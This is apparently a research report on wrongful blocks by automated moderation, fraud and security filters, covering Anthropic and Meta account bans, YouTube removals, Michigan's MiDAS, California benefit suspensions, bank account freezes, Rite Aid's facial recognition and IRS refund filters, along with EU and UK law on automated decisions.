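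In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans (Anthropic, 2026). Its newest figures, for the first half of 2026, are 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The table adds the two previous periods, from updates Anthropic published in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and August 2025.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Bans reversed |
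|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose about eightfold from one half-year to the next, and reversals rose about 25-fold. The classifiers may have become less accurate, or one faulty rule may have banned many people who then appealed successfully. Staff may also have become more willing to reverse bans. The percentages are approximate because staff may decide an appeal in a later period than the ban. Anthropic warns of slow replies on its help page, so some of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided when the company counted the reversals.

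Applying the appeal success rate to all bans assumes that users who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, which may not be true. Under that assumption, about 47,000 of the 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 (3.3%) would have been wrong, as would 1.2 million bans in the first half of 2026.

Nothing in the data supports that assumption. If staff decide every appeal correctly, the number of wrongful bans is the number of reversals divided by $a_w$, the share of wrongly banned users who appeal. Anthropic's figures do not reveal that share. For the first half of 2026, different guesses give very different answers:

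| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 3.5%, the same as everyone else | 1.2 million | 10.6% |
| 1% | 4.2 million | 37% |

All four rows fit the published totals. A spammer with a thousand fake accounts may not bother to appeal, which would make the first rows more likely. But an honest user who had barely tried Claude might switch to another chatbot instead of appealing, and a determined abuser might appeal every ban.

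The appeal figures set no useful upper limit on the number of wrongful bans. About 11 million bans drew no appeal, and the totals don't show how many of those were wrong. At least 42,000 bans were wrong, assuming staff never restored an account that deserved its ban. If staff also rejected some justified appeals, every estimate in the table is too low.

To narrow the range, Anthropic could review a random sample of the bans that nobody appealed. If 20 out of 1,000 were wrong, the estimate for that group would be about 220,000 wrongful bans, plus or minus 96,000. Reviewers could also write to the people in the sample to ask for their side. Some would not reply, but the auditor would know how many, and would hear from people who had not thought an appeal worth the trouble.

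Employees whose laptops lose their connection will probably call the help desk within the hour, so the appeal rate for isolated laptops may be close to 100%. The number of laptops released after these calls could then be a good measure of wrongful isolations. It would work less well for accounts that run automated jobs, and for people on leave who have not noticed the block.

### YouTube's automated removals in 2020

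A change in how a platform makes decisions can show whether appeals respond to its error rate. In spring 2020, the pandemic sent many of YouTube's human reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let automated systems remove more videos without human review rather than remove only what the remaining reviewers could check. It knowingly accepted more wrongful removals, especially under its policies on violent extremism and child safety.

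Tubefilter (2020), a news site about online video, gives figures for the last quarter of 2019. Its *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter After COVID* compares the next two quarters.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Removals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 109,000 | 24,000 | 1.8% | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 2.7% | 25% |
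| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 2.9% | 50% |

The success rate of appeals doubled, as expected if more removals were wrong, but the share of removals that creators appealed barely changed. A company that tracked only the appeal rate would have seen almost nothing unusual.

The two 2020 quarters can even produce an estimate of the error rate, if one is willing to make some strong assumptions. Suppose that staff decided every appeal correctly and that creators were as likely to appeal in the second quarter as in the first. Successful appeals as a share of removals then equal $\theta a_w$, and failed appeals equal $(1-\theta)a_c$:

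| | January–March | April–June |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta a_w$ | 0.67% | 1.41% |
| $(1-\theta)a_c$ | 2.05% | 1.44% |

If $a_w$ and $a_c$ are the same in both quarters, the only solution is that 21% of removals were wrong in the first quarter and 45% in the second.

However, YouTube changed the consequences of a removal at the same time. It stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can lead to a creator losing the whole channel, for most videos removed without human review. Creators then had less reason to appeal, but nobody measured how much their behaviour changed. If both groups were a fifth less likely to appeal in the second quarter, the same equations give error rates of 7% and 18%, and the estimate falls by more than half.

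YouTube also assigned extra staff to appeals, which may have affected their decisions. Creators had 30 days to appeal, according to Google's *Transparency Report*, so some appeals in each quarter concerned removals from the previous one. The episode is good evidence that automation without review increased wrongful removals, particularly since YouTube said so itself, but poor evidence of how many there were. YouTube brought back more human moderators later that year, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause*.

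### The Oversight Board and disabled accounts

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled for the first time on a permanently disabled account. The decision, *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for leaving the journalist at risk for so long. Meta had acted only after she complained to employees she knew.

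The ban was not an automated mistake, but the case drew more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost their own accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others had lost their accounts after strangers took them over. Some could not appeal, and others received a refusal within moments, which they took to mean that no person had read the appeal.

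These commenters chose to write in, and people who accepted their bans had little reason to do so. The Board called the experiences anecdotal. Even if all 750 comments were accurate, they could not show what share of Meta's bans were wrong. Based on the comments, though, an auditor could treat accounts disabled over alleged child exploitation as a separate group in a stratified sample, and use Meta's logs to count the appeals it had refused within a minute.

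The Board treated the case as a pilot, so it set out principles for all social media companies rather than making formal recommendations. Users should be able to find clear rules on what leads to a permanent ban. They should also be able to learn which rule they broke and what part automation played, and still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing access to the account. Companies should publish detailed figures on disabled accounts and share information about credible threats of violence.

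The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and it wants borderline cases to get priority for human review. It argues that an appeal is ineffective if it merely puts the same decision through "the same automated process".

Human review of appeals is far more practical than human review of every block. If the owners of Facebook's 108.7 million closed EU accounts had appealed as often as Anthropic's users (3.5%), they would have filed about 3.8 million appeals in six months. About 100 people working seven hours a day could review these at two minutes each. A more careful ten-minute review of each appeal would take about 500 people.

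The Board also found that Instagram has no temporary suspensions. Short of a permanent ban, its main penalty is to stop an account from broadcasting live, which only users with more than 1,000 followers can do. A temporary suspension would reduce the harm of a wrongful decision, because the user would get the account back even if the appeal failed.

Complaints about Meta's bans continued after the ruling. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation from July. Meta had announced in March that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off staff who did that work. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost an appeal against a ban for alleged fraud and was told, "You cannot request another review of this decision." More than 60,000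 people had signed a petition for explanations and human review.

In another case, Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material. A good appeal could have uncovered that hackers had taken over the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Easier account recovery also has risks, though. In May, hackers had used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts.

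Constantin reports that Meta said older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta also said its newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than people do and find 10% more rule-breaking. The new tools may well be better, but if the 13% refers to mistakes per decision, they would still make more mistakes in total once they made about 15% more decisions than people had.

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for mistakenly removing the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, ahead of the midterm elections. The Board said Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the error. It also asked why the account was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which can guarantee human review before a serious penalty. A programme like this protects prominent accounts, but people like Hanson and Rodney have to rely on appeals.

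The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced the Board's second case about a disabled account on December 2. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, after two users reported it and a human reviewer checked the picture. The announcement labels the case a user appeal, but also says that Meta referred it and that the owner never appealed. Meta also referred the first case, and the Board received no statement from that account's owner, so in neither case does the Board have an owner's argument that the ban was a mistake.

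## Official investigations of fraud and security filters

Unlike appeals, an official investigation can include people who never appealed, because the state can order an agency or a bank to reopen old cases and hand over internal documents. The investigations below concern unemployment benefits, bank accounts, shop security and tax refunds. None of the filters was an AI agent that investigates each case, and one consisted of just three rules, so the investigations are weak evidence of how often an AI security agent would be wrong. They are better evidence of what organisations do when a filter makes mistakes and who eventually notices.

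### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. A finding of fraud brought a penalty, and in most cases no employee looked at the evidence first.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that its fraud findings were wrong 93% of the time, appears in the headline of Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It comes from a first review, which covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final count. Staff re-examined 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

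| Original decision | Cases | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

If the first batch belongs entirely to the computer-only group, about 75% of the decisions in the rest of that group were wrong. The 93% figure was therefore correct, but only for an unrepresentative part of the cases.

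In most of the reversed cases, the agency says, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An auditor who asked only whether MiDAS had found a real overpayment would have scored many of these cases as correct. Reviewers of security blocks must likewise decide whether a block was correct when an employee broke a rule but was not an attacker.

In other cases there was not even an overpayment. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the agency had averaged them over the weeks. Suppose a worker earns \$7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives \$600 for every week, so the worker appears to have hidden \$600 a week while on benefits. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance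 fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of the reversals so far to averaged wages. Those reversals were in cases where staff had taken part in the original decision. An investigator who started from the averaged figures would have had the same false evidence that the computer used.

The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped, because the computer may have referred a different kind of case to them. But the process that involved an investigator was a poor safeguard, because it was still wrong in 44% of unappealed cases.

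The Michigan cases also show how often automated accusations are wrong when nobody contests them, which appeal figures usually don't reveal. Claimants had resolved only 4,955 cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found fraud upheld in only 8% of appeals. Among the computer-only cases without an appeal, the agency later upheld 15%. People who did not appeal were thus wrongly accused nearly as often as those who did. One likely reason is that many never had a fair chance to appeal, since the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify the accused properly. The two groups could differ much more where notices work better.

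As far as public accounts show, the agency's routine checks did not find the fault. Bridge Michigan credits Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, with exposing it. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the first review, and claimants sued in federal court. The agency stopped computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that made that change binding. The review ended in August 2017. The state said it was refunding more than \$20.8 million. That averages about \$470 per reversed case, though many claimants may have paid nothing and others much more. In 2019 Michigan's governor put Gray in charge of the agency.

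### California's suspended claims

In December 2020 California's Employment Development Department hired a consultant to screen nearly 10 million unemployment claims for signs of fraud. The consultant flagged 1.1 million, and the department stopped payment on those claims without warning the claimants. To be paid again, claimants had to prove their identity through a new online service.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's independent adviser, reported in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that 600,000 of the 1.1 million suspended claims (55%) turned out to be legitimate. These claimants went several weeks without benefits. The total is less certain, because the office (2021) had earlier counted 1.4 million suspended claims. If that count and the 600,000 are both correct, 43% of the suspended claims were legitimate.

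Both percentages are lower limits because the 600,000 include only people who passed the identity check. The Analyst raises the same problem with another department figure, a fraud estimate that included every claimant who did not confirm their identity. Some had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to send in documents.

The department had good reason to look for fraud. The state estimated that \$18.7 billion, or about 13%, of the \$146 billion in temporary federal benefits may have gone to fraudsters. If every suspended claimant who never passed the check was a fraudster, 45% of the suspensions were correct. The consultant's screening may well have selected claims that were more likely than average to be fraudulent, even though most of the people whose payments it stopped were honest.

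The Analyst criticized the order in which the department acted. The department could have notified people and given them 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying. If 500,000 claims were fraudulent and each drew \$300 a week (an invented figure), another 30 days of payments would have come to about \$640 million, much of it impossible to recover. But stopping payments first left 600,000 unemployed people without benefits for weeks. A shorter deadline, or a hold on only the claims with the strongest signs of fraud, would have reduced both the fraud losses and the hardship.

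The identity check was also a poor fallback because the department could not keep up with the people who needed help. Earlier in the pandemic, fewer than 1% of callers to its call centres reached a staff member, and each field office had an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail. Over the same period, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims, nearly all because identity documents had not arrived or staff had not processed them in time. About 200,000 of these claimants appealed, and the appeals board ruled in favour of 78% of them.

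California's legislature had ordered the department to report each week how many claimants it found ineligible. The department's published total up to June 2021 was 705,000. It left out the 3.4 million because it classed them as having broken a procedural rule, not as "ineligible". An auditor who relied on the reports would have missed more than four fifths of the people turned away.

The mass suspension itself was easy for outsiders to see. The Analyst questioned it within weeks, and LAist reported that state lawmakers' offices had become unofficial help lines for people who could not reach the department.

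### Frozen bank accounts

Many of the same Californians received their benefits on prepaid cards from Bank of America. Thieves were emptying some of these cards, and in the summer of 2020 the bank received a surge of reports about payments that cardholders had not made. US law requires banks to investigate such reports. *In the Matter of Bank of America, N.A.* (2022), a settlement with a federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes what the bank did instead. The bank neither admitted nor denied most of the CFPB's findings.

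Until September 2020, an investigator might compare the place of a withdrawal with the cardholder's home, look at footage from the cash machine or phone the cardholder. From September 28, the bank ran each report through a filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank automatically rejected it and froze the card, so people who had reported a theft also lost access to the rest of their money.

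The bank knew that the filter would catch honest people. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that identifying real fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". The bank also ran the filter over more than 11,000 older reports that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports from wrongly refused customers that the bank rejected without further investigation. More than 100,000 cardholders had reports that matched the filter. These numbers show the scale of the harm but not the filter's precision, because the order does not count correct rejections. Some rejections were certainly correct, since the CFPB acknowledges in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million* that a significant number of criminals were filing false reports.

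Getting a card unfrozen was needlessly hard. The bank's rejection letters to Californians did not mention the freeze, and some of its agents wrongly blamed the state for it. Until March 2021 the bank generally sent these customers to the state department to prove their identity, although the department was resolving only 1% of its calls in August. The bank made exceptions for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. As with Dunnagan's Google account, people got results by drawing attention to a case after the ordinary process had failed. Other customers waited weeks or months, and some faced eviction or lost their cars.

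The bank stopped relying on the filter alone in June 2021, after a little over eight months. A July 2022 order required the bank to repay the disputed money, pay a lump sum for the time each account stayed frozen, and let an independent administrator consider claims for larger losses. Most accounting of wrongful blocks includes only the disputed money. The order also bars the bank from freezing a benefit card because of a filter alone. Two regulators together fined the bank \$225 million.

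Wells Fargo's freezes lasted much longer and involved employees from the start. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (2022) describes a system that flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank typically froze all of a customer's accounts when it believed that a deposit was fraudulent. More than a million customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

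According to the CFPB's order, the filter sent accounts to employees. The CFPB's press release suggests instead that nobody checked, because the agency wrote there that the bank acted on the determination of "a faulty automated filter". Either the employees accepted the filter's results too readily, perhaps through automation bias, or they judged the deposits well and the bank's rule was too harsh. The order does not report how many of the deposits were genuine, so it does not show which of these happened.

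Even a correct suspicion of fraud did not justify freezing the whole account. If a customer with \$3,000 in wages deposits a forged cheque for \$400, perhaps unknowingly, holding the \$400 stops the loss, while freezing the account also blocks access to the wages. The bank later switched to holding individual deposits where that was enough, and the order required this. The bank repaid more than \$160 million, roughly \$160 per customer.

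Some of the orders against both banks have since ended. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that its order had ended. Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*, reported in June 2026 that the second regulator, the OCC, had ended its order against Bank of America. According to the CFPB (2025), a similar order against U.S. Bank over its unemployment cards ended in September 2025, after the bank had paid a \$15 million penalty and made repayments.

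### Facial recognition at Rite Aid

Shops can also block people by treating them as known thieves. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From about October 2012 to July 2020, Rite Aid had used cameras in hundreds of its stores to compare shoppers' faces with a database of people it suspected of theft or other misconduct. When the system found a match, it alerted employees, who might follow the shopper, order them to leave or call the police.

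The FTC alleged thousands of false matches. In one case, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single database entry in under five days, at more than 130 stores on both coasts. In another, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. False matches were also more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly white ones.

Errors accumulate quickly when a system compares each face with a long list. If $q$ is the chance of a false match with one entry and $N$ the number of entries, and the comparisons are independent, an innocent shopper's chance of at least one false match is

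$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With an invented $q$ of one in a million and a list of 10,000 entries, each innocent visitor has about a 1% chance of triggering a false alert. If 130 stores each had 1,000 innocent visitors a day, the system would raise about 1,300 false alerts daily. Adding poor photographs to the list, as the FTC says Rite Aid did, raises $q$ for those entries. The same arithmetic applies to a security system that checks every file or address against a long list of suspects.

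Nobody can say what share of Rite Aid's alerts was wrong. The FTC alleged that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before installing it and had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. Employees were supposed to check the alerts, but the company had not properly trained them to expect mistakes. A Reuters investigation made the programme widely known in July 2020, nearly eight years after it began, and Rite Aid then said it had switched the cameras off.

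The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to test any similar automated system, and facial recognition after the ban, before use and at least once a year afterwards. The tests had to reproduce store conditions, measure how often the system was wrong, and check whether errors varied by characteristics such as race, sex and age. Rite Aid also had to investigate complaints and shut down any system whose risks it could not control. These terms are closer to a proper audit plan than anything in the bank orders, which restrict what a bank may do after a flag but set no target for the flag's accuracy. The settlement gave no money to the people wrongly accused. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so it is not known whether the required tests could have made facial recognition safe enough to bring back.

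### Tax refunds

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs the only filter here with a published error figure that covers many years. Thieves file tax returns in other people's names to collect the refunds. Before paying, the IRS screens returns with identity-theft filters (76 in the 2025 filing season). It tries to clear each flagged return using its own data. If it can't, it holds the refund and writes to the taxpayer, who must confirm the return online, by phone, by mail or in person.

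The IRS calls its main measure the "false detection rate", the share of flagged returns that turn out to be legitimate. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, has called the same figure the "false positive rate", according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *MSP #5*. It is one minus precision, not the false positive rate as this report uses the term for other filters. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention* (2026) gives both this figure and one closer to the usual false positive rate. In 2024 the filters flagged 2.4 million legitimate returns, more than half of all the returns they flagged but only 1.4% of all returns filed.

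Government Executive (2024) reports the Advocate's yearly rates for 2020 and 2022, the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024) reports the rate for 2021, and the Inspector General reports the rates for the other years.

| Year | Flagged returns that were legitimate |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 59% on average, between 47% and 63% |
| 2020 | 62% |
| 2021 | Over 61% |
| 2022 | Below 50% |
| 2023 | 55% |
| 2024 | 52% |

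No rate is available yet for 2025 or 2026. The number of returns flagged in the main filing season rose from more than 2.1 million in 2025 (National Taxpayer Advocate, 2025) to 2.6 million in 2026 (National Taxpayer Advocate, *Objectives Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate finds problems with tax refund delays and taxpayer service* reports 71% for 2019, but that figure is for a separate set of filters for other kinds of refund fraud.

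The rate was lower in 2022 to 2024 than in 2020 and 2021, but publishing it has not produced a steady decline. The Advocate had been pressing for a reduction for years, and in 2018 the IRS refused the office's request to set a maximum acceptable rate. By 2022 the IRS had a goal of less than 50%, which public pressure may well have helped it accept, and it met that goal. The rate then rose again, and CPA Practice Advisor (2024) reports that the Advocate recommended keeping it consistently below 50%.

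The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the filters. If thieves file more false returns, precision improves even if the filters stay the same, as with hostile logins. The IRS also runs a second analysis each week to drop flagged returns that are unlikely to be theft, which spares honest taxpayers a letter. It dropped almost 634,000 returns this way from 2023 to 2025. If the IRS excludes those returns from the rate, the rate falls even though the first filter is no better.

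The 52% probably understates the errors as well. In 2024 the filters flagged 4.4 million returns. About 2.4 million were legitimate, and by late December the IRS had confirmed 185,000 as identity theft. That leaves some 1.8 million that were neither. Many must have come from thieves who could not pass the identity check, but some will have come from honest people who never saw the letter or could not get through. Depending on how the 1.8 million divide, the share of wrongful holds lies anywhere between 55% and 96%. (The lower figure differs from 52% because the counts cover calendar years and were not final.)

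One change to the filters illustrates the trade-off. In 2024, the IRS stopped excluding a certain type of return from some filters because fraud of that type was rising. The Inspector General redacted the type, presumably to avoid helping thieves.

| | 2023 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns flagged | 78,000 | 263,000 | 185,000 |
| Legitimate | 17,000 (22%) | 131,500 (50%) | 114,500 |
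| Not found legitimate | 61,000 | 131,500 | 70,500 |

The overall precision for this group in 2024 was about 50%, but only about 38% of the additional returns were not found legitimate. Someone deciding whether to widen a filter needs the second number. Part of the increase came from growth in fraud, so even 38% may make the change look better than it was.

The Inspector General nevertheless judged the filters favourably, and the review is the closest to a positive official audit among these cases. The filters stopped \$4.2 billion in fraudulent refunds in 2024 and another \$2.8 billion by November 2025. The 2024 amount works out to \$1,750 saved for each of the 2.4 million legitimate returns wrongly held, and a short refund delay usually costs a taxpayer far less than that. The IRS adds that missing a fraudulent return is worse for taxpayers too, because a person whose account already contains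 a thief's return waits about 18 months for the agency to fix it.

But the people whose returns are delayed do not receive the savings, and many of them can't afford to wait. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Most Serious Problems* (2024) reports that most of the 4.8 million returns held in 2022 came from people with incomes below 250% of the poverty level. The IRS takes 13 days on average to process a return after the taxpayer confirms it, but the Inspector General did not examine how long people take to confirm. In the 2026 season, the identity confirmation phone line received 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them. One person may call many times and most people confirm online, so this does not mean that 81% of people failed to confirm, but anyone who could not use the website was unlikely to reach staff on any one call.

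The audit is also a limited test of accuracy. The Inspector General's staff obtained the IRS's own error figures and checked that a sample of its records matched the original databases, but they did not judge a fresh sample of held returns themselves.

### How the faults came to light

| Case | Human check | How the fault became public | How long the practice lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fraud findings | Investigator in about a third of reviewed cases | Claimants' advocates, a lawsuit, the state auditor | 22 months |
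| California suspensions | Identity check after payments stopped | Claimants, lawmakers, the Legislative Analyst | One mass action |
| Bank of America | None for flagged reports | Complaints, federal regulators | Over 8 months |
| Wells Fargo | Employee review of flagged accounts | Federal regulators | More than 5 years |
| Rite Aid | Store employees | Journalists, then a federal regulator | Nearly 8 years |
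| Tax refunds | Data checks, then confirmation by the taxpayer | Published rates and regular outside reviews | Still in use |

None of the official accounts of the first five cases credits an internal audit with exposing the problem. Bank of America, however, expected errors and judged that reviewing them would be too much work. Its own monitoring did catch the opposite mistake. From early October to early December 2020, a fault kept the bank from freezing flagged cards as intended. Staff discovered this, and the bank froze the cards around December 17. The bank itself paid for missed freezes, which may explain why that kind of error got attention sooner.

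The faults that affected many people at once came to light fastest. California's suspensions reached the legislature within weeks because more than a million people lost their payments around the same date. Wells Fargo froze a similar number of customers' accounts, but over more than five years, so each customer could mistake the freeze for an isolated dispute with the bank. An AI security agent's errors would probably also come to light slowly if they affected people at different times.

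Where people reviewed the filter's decisions in Michigan, at Wells Fargo and at Rite Aid, they did not prevent the harm. Michigan's staff were working from false wage data, Wells Fargo's followed a rule that froze too much, and Rite Aid's had little training. More reviewers would not have fixed any of these problems. The checks with the best record used information the filter did not have. The IRS cleared 955,000 flagged returns in 2024 and 2025 by looking at further data, without contacting the taxpayers, and cleared millions more after taxpayers confirmed them. Bank of America used to make this kind of check by phoning customers and looking at camera footage, but it stopped doing both.

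Investigators choose cases because something appears to have gone badly wrong, so the average of these error rates shouldn't be applied to filters in general. The tax filters are a partial exception because outside offices examine them repeatedly, whether or not there is a scandal. Yet even these filters, which saved billions of dollars, were wrong in a majority of their holds.

Michigan's review is the easiest of these for another organisation to copy because it needed no new technology. Staff reopened the cases nobody had appealed, recorded separately whether a person had been involved, and published both results. A company with an AI security agent could review a year of isolations the same way in much less time, if it had kept the evidence each one was based on.

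## Legal responsibility when a legitimate user is blocked

A wrongly blocked person needs to know the reason and to reach a human who can undo the block, and may also want compensation. How much the law helps depends on where the person lives and on what the system blocked. Lawmakers have exempted many security and fraud tools from the newest rules on automated decisions. The court judgments below involve credit scores, ride-hailing accounts, a social network and antivirus software, not AI security agents, so they only suggest how courts might treat such an agent.

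### The right to a human decision

In the EU, the main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Freezing an account that holds someone's wages would probably qualify, but declining a payment for a snack probably would not. An employee whose laptop is offline for an hour would also struggle to show a significant effect.

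A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law must contain its own safeguards. The regulation's preamble includes fraud prevention and the security of a service among the purposes such a law could serve, but the preamble is not itself such a law. A platform that disables accounts automatically must therefore still meet one of the three conditions.

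Article 22 therefore rarely stops a company from blocking first. Its practical value is the review it requires afterwards, and a company can avoid even that duty if a human takes a real part in the original decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the evidence, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

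The analysts in Bono's experiment had read the emails and were free to disagree with the agent, so a court would probably treat their review as more than symbolic and count their decisions as human. A company could therefore fall outside Article 22 even if its reviewers missed more than half of the wrongful blocks, as these analysts did.

The United Kingdom loosened the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles that took effect in February 2026. A company can now make significant decisions by automation alone on most legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase ministers can define further.

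Under one of the remaining British limits, a company may not make significant decisions by automation alone if it relies on the simplified legal ground that the Act created for using personal data to detect or prevent crime. To disable accounts automatically, it needs another ground, usually its ordinary legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the user's.

### The right to a reason

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided who must provide this information when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms but kept the details secret, and argued that only the bank had made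 a decision.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the bank would be unable to give one and the agency would not have to. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores, if its customers follow them closely and the resulting refusals seriously affect people. That company could then owe an explanation to someone with whom it has no contract.

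A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with what the explanation must contain. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union states in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central requirement, an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, but the court suggested that telling people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different might.

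A company that considers the explanation a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that national law cannot decide the outcome of this balancing in advance. Austria had excluded trade secrets from the right of access altogether, which the GDPR does not allow.

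The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that hosting services must send users a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict content, citing the law or term of service they relied on. The same duty covers suspended accounts, and the statement must disclose any use of automation. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Article 20 of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and forbids fully automated ones, though small companies are generally exempt. A platform that rejected complaints within moments, as some Meta users described to the Oversight Board, would have trouble showing that it complied.

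The Act does not clearly cover every wrongful block. Its duties apply when a platform acts because a user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. A platform that freezes an account because a thief may have taken it over could argue that it acted for neither reason. Platforms also don't have to provide a statement of reasons when they act against deceptive high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam. This exemption applies only if the content is in fact deceptive high-volume commercial content, but the platform decides that before the user has had a chance to dispute it.

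An employer's internal network is not an online platform, so an employee with an isolated laptop can't use these rules. The GDPR still applies to the employee's data, but the help desk is likely to be faster than a formal request, which the employer normally has a month to answer.

### Security tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, including logging, accuracy and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Most fraud detection and cybersecurity systems fall outside that class. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, for example, but that entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. It therefore covers a bank's model that refuses loans to people with low credit scores, but not one that freezes accounts over suspected fraud.

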